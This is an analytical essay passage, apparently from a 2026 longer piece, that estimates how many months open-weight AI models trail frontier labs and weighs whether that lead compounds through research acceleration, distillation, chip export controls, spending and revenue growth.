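| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
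| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The gap between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that the shorter estimates may be too low. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so an open model may match a closed one on familiar tests but do worse on a customer's own problems. Estimates for a single model also vary with the measure used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, level with Claude 3 Opus, which makes it nearly ten months behind. SemiAnalysis, using an average of four benchmarks, found that the same model roughly matched GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier.

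Gaps in score can change even faster. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its main index, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later, it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models in between.

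All these estimates exclude the leaders' unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's acceleration looks clearer when the data include internal models. If Anthropic's best internal model is two months ahead of its best public one, Kimi's real lag is about five months instead of three. Moonshot also holds models back, but not for long in this case, since customers could rent K3.1 Pro 12 days before they could download it. The internal gap matters most for compounding because a developer does its research with the best model it has.

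A model that is months behind the leaders can still be dangerous or useful. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test from October in which an open model, GLM 5.3, turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. Likewise, a model that can do the fixed job a customer needs done is useful to that customer, even if another model could do it months earlier.

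### What three months is worth

As with national economies, a constant lag in months can hide a growing gap between developers. Suppose that some input to capability, such as compute adjusted for better methods, grows *g*-fold each year. A follower who is *m* months behind has less of it than the leader by a factor of

*g*^(*m*/12).

| Growth of the input per year | Three months behind | Six months behind |
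|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.4 | 2 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100-fold | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 5.6 | 32 |

Anthropic's compute spending has grown roughly fourfold a year. If AI research doubled the pace of progress for everyone, tenfold annual growth would become 100-fold, and the input of a follower who stayed three months behind would fall from a bit over half of the leader's to less than a third. The table doesn't show how these ratios translate into skill. A model trained with 1.8 times as much compute is usually only a little better, but in a contest such as hacking, a small difference in skill might decide who wins.

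The same arithmetic gives a rough check on whether Anthropic's speed-up has compounded. Suppose open models were three months behind in October 2025, and the leader then doubled its speed while they continued at the old one. After a year, open models would be nine months of progress, at the old speed, past the leader's October 2025 level. The leader would have passed that point after four and a half months, so the measured lag would have grown to seven and a half months. With METR's lower speed-up figure of 1.4, it would have grown to about five and a half months.

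Most estimates from general indexes are instead between two and four months. The followers have apparently sped up too, by their own efforts or by learning from the leaders. This is decent evidence that the lead in public models did not compound at the faster rate over the past year. It is weaker evidence against the slower rate, because the expected change of two or three months is smaller than the disagreement between tests. It also doesn't cover any lead in models that developers haven't released.

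### How rivals catch up

Davidson thought the best objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest was that the others could copy it. AI companies can copy each other in several ways, and the simplest is to use published methods. SDPO came from a public paper, and models did better on Epoch AI's test after reading it. OpenAI also released its loss data to help the industry agree on safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

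Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is more contentious. American developers accuse Chinese ones of relying on it, and in 2026 they tightened their defences. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes what followed as a test of whether Chinese companies could advance without copying. They released no flagship model for about two months, which sceptics took as a sign that they could not. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. The company had already credited the previous version, K3, to its own changes in architecture and training, such as a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights).

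K3.1 Pro shows that the new defences did not stop Moonshot, but not how much distillation contributed. The company could have used outputs it gathered earlier, and developers can combine distilled data with their own inventions. The best test would be whether Chinese flagship models stay three or four months behind through 2027.

Staff also carry know-how between companies. A researcher who changes employers can bring the kind of information that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, or at least remember which experiments failed, and employers can't restrict what people remember as easily as they can restrict documents. Less know-how would spread this way if AI took over research, but for now the companies still depend on human researchers, who can change jobs.

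None of this helps a rival without chips, and Chinese developers have far fewer of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Many Chinese companies have therefore rented Nvidia chips they could not import from data centres in other countries.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this practice. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If Moonshot loses this access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten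 Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Slower releases alone would increase the lag a lot. If Moonshot released a model every six months, each 64 days behind the leaders, the lag would average about five months. With one release a year, it would average about eight. These estimates leave out other open developers, who might fill the gap, and the likelihood that a company with fewer chips would release models that are further behind to begin with. The leaders would then pull away from their Chinese rivals because a government had cut off a channel of diffusion, which would leave their American rivals no worse off.

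### Several rivals and thin protection

The cost of competing at the frontier keeps most companies out. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives capital spending plans for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. No startup could match this, but Amazon, the largest spender of the four, accounts for only 30% of the total. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that this spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

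Compute is spread similarly among the developers themselves. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 28% of the chips used by the five developers that Epoch AI tracks, and Google DeepMind had 26%. The estimates are too uncertain to tell which had more.

These figures show a few strong rivals, which is a different problem from a single winner. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that counting models can make the market look more open than it is. Several competing models may run on the same company's cloud or depend on the same chip supplier, and a business that has built its data, security and training around one provider will find it expensive to switch. Revenue from better models also pays for more compute, which is the reinvestment step in the runaway-winner argument. But all the large companies can reinvest at the same time, and new chip supply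 is coming from companies other than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed chips doubled in a single quarter of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

Competition from open models limits what the leaders can charge. Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Once the weights were public, other companies with chips could offer the model too. A leader is the only seller of a new skill until open models or another closed developer match it. After that, the price of the skill falls towards the cost of running the model, as the wages of Hanson's emulated lawyers fell towards the cost of running them.

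A leader can still earn a lot by always having the next skill to sell. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes a balance in which open models make known tasks very cheap while the best closed ones "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks". Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation. It also says that closed developers could train continuously on feedback from their users, an advantage that may be harder to copy. More users would then improve the model, which would attract more users.

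Revenue growth is the best evidence for the view that one company will pull away. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, a company with a third of its rival's revenue would catch up in about a year and, if the rates held, pull ahead to nearly three times its rival's revenue a year later. But tenfold growth can't continue for long, because customers would soon have to spend more money than they have. Anthropic's rise also eroded OpenAI's earlier lead, which had looked hard to overcome.

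The companies rank differently again by usage. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users, while Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, so OpenAI's lead is larger than it looks. But a company can have a huge consumer audience and still be losing the customers who build agents. In July, none of Google's models was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers pay to use models.

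High revenue for developers and large gains for users can go together, but they don't have to. If a business saves $1 million a year by using AI and pays $100,000 for it, the business keeps most of the gain. If only one company could supply the model, it could charge $900,000 for the same work. Todd thinks revenue understates the value of AI because open-source competition keeps prices so low. Marciniak worries about layers where that competition is weaker, such as cloud services, whose owners can collect more of the gain whichever model wins.

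### Does the outside world set the pace?

A lead of a few months matters little if customers take years to change how they work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take roughly this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended work. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

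The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, by contrast sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave even odds of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Cotra's extrapolation is similar and implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

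Kapoor and colleagues' argument about slow adoption is more convincing for the wider economy. A hospital that rents a better model still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, so a rival model that arrives three months later will probably be in time to compete for the contract. But an AI developer improving its own models has to change only its own organisation, and its staff already want to use the tools. Slow adoption therefore protects rivals in most markets, but the research lead itself may not stay small.

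The AI Futures forecast has the opposite weakness. It depends heavily on a recent speed-up, but Google reported none in October, and nostalgebraist suggests a cause that would not compound. Epoch AI's test and the internal records that Naam compiled also suggest that models remain much worse at open-ended research than at the tasks benchmarks measure. If the forecast is right, models should soon start to invent methods as good as SDPO without having read about them, and the leader's rate of progress should rise again with no new training technique to explain it. Rivals' lag would show whether the leader was keeping the benefit. If rivals stayed three or four months behind while everyone accelerated, the ratio between leader and follower would still grow, but the follower would reach each level three or four months after the leader.
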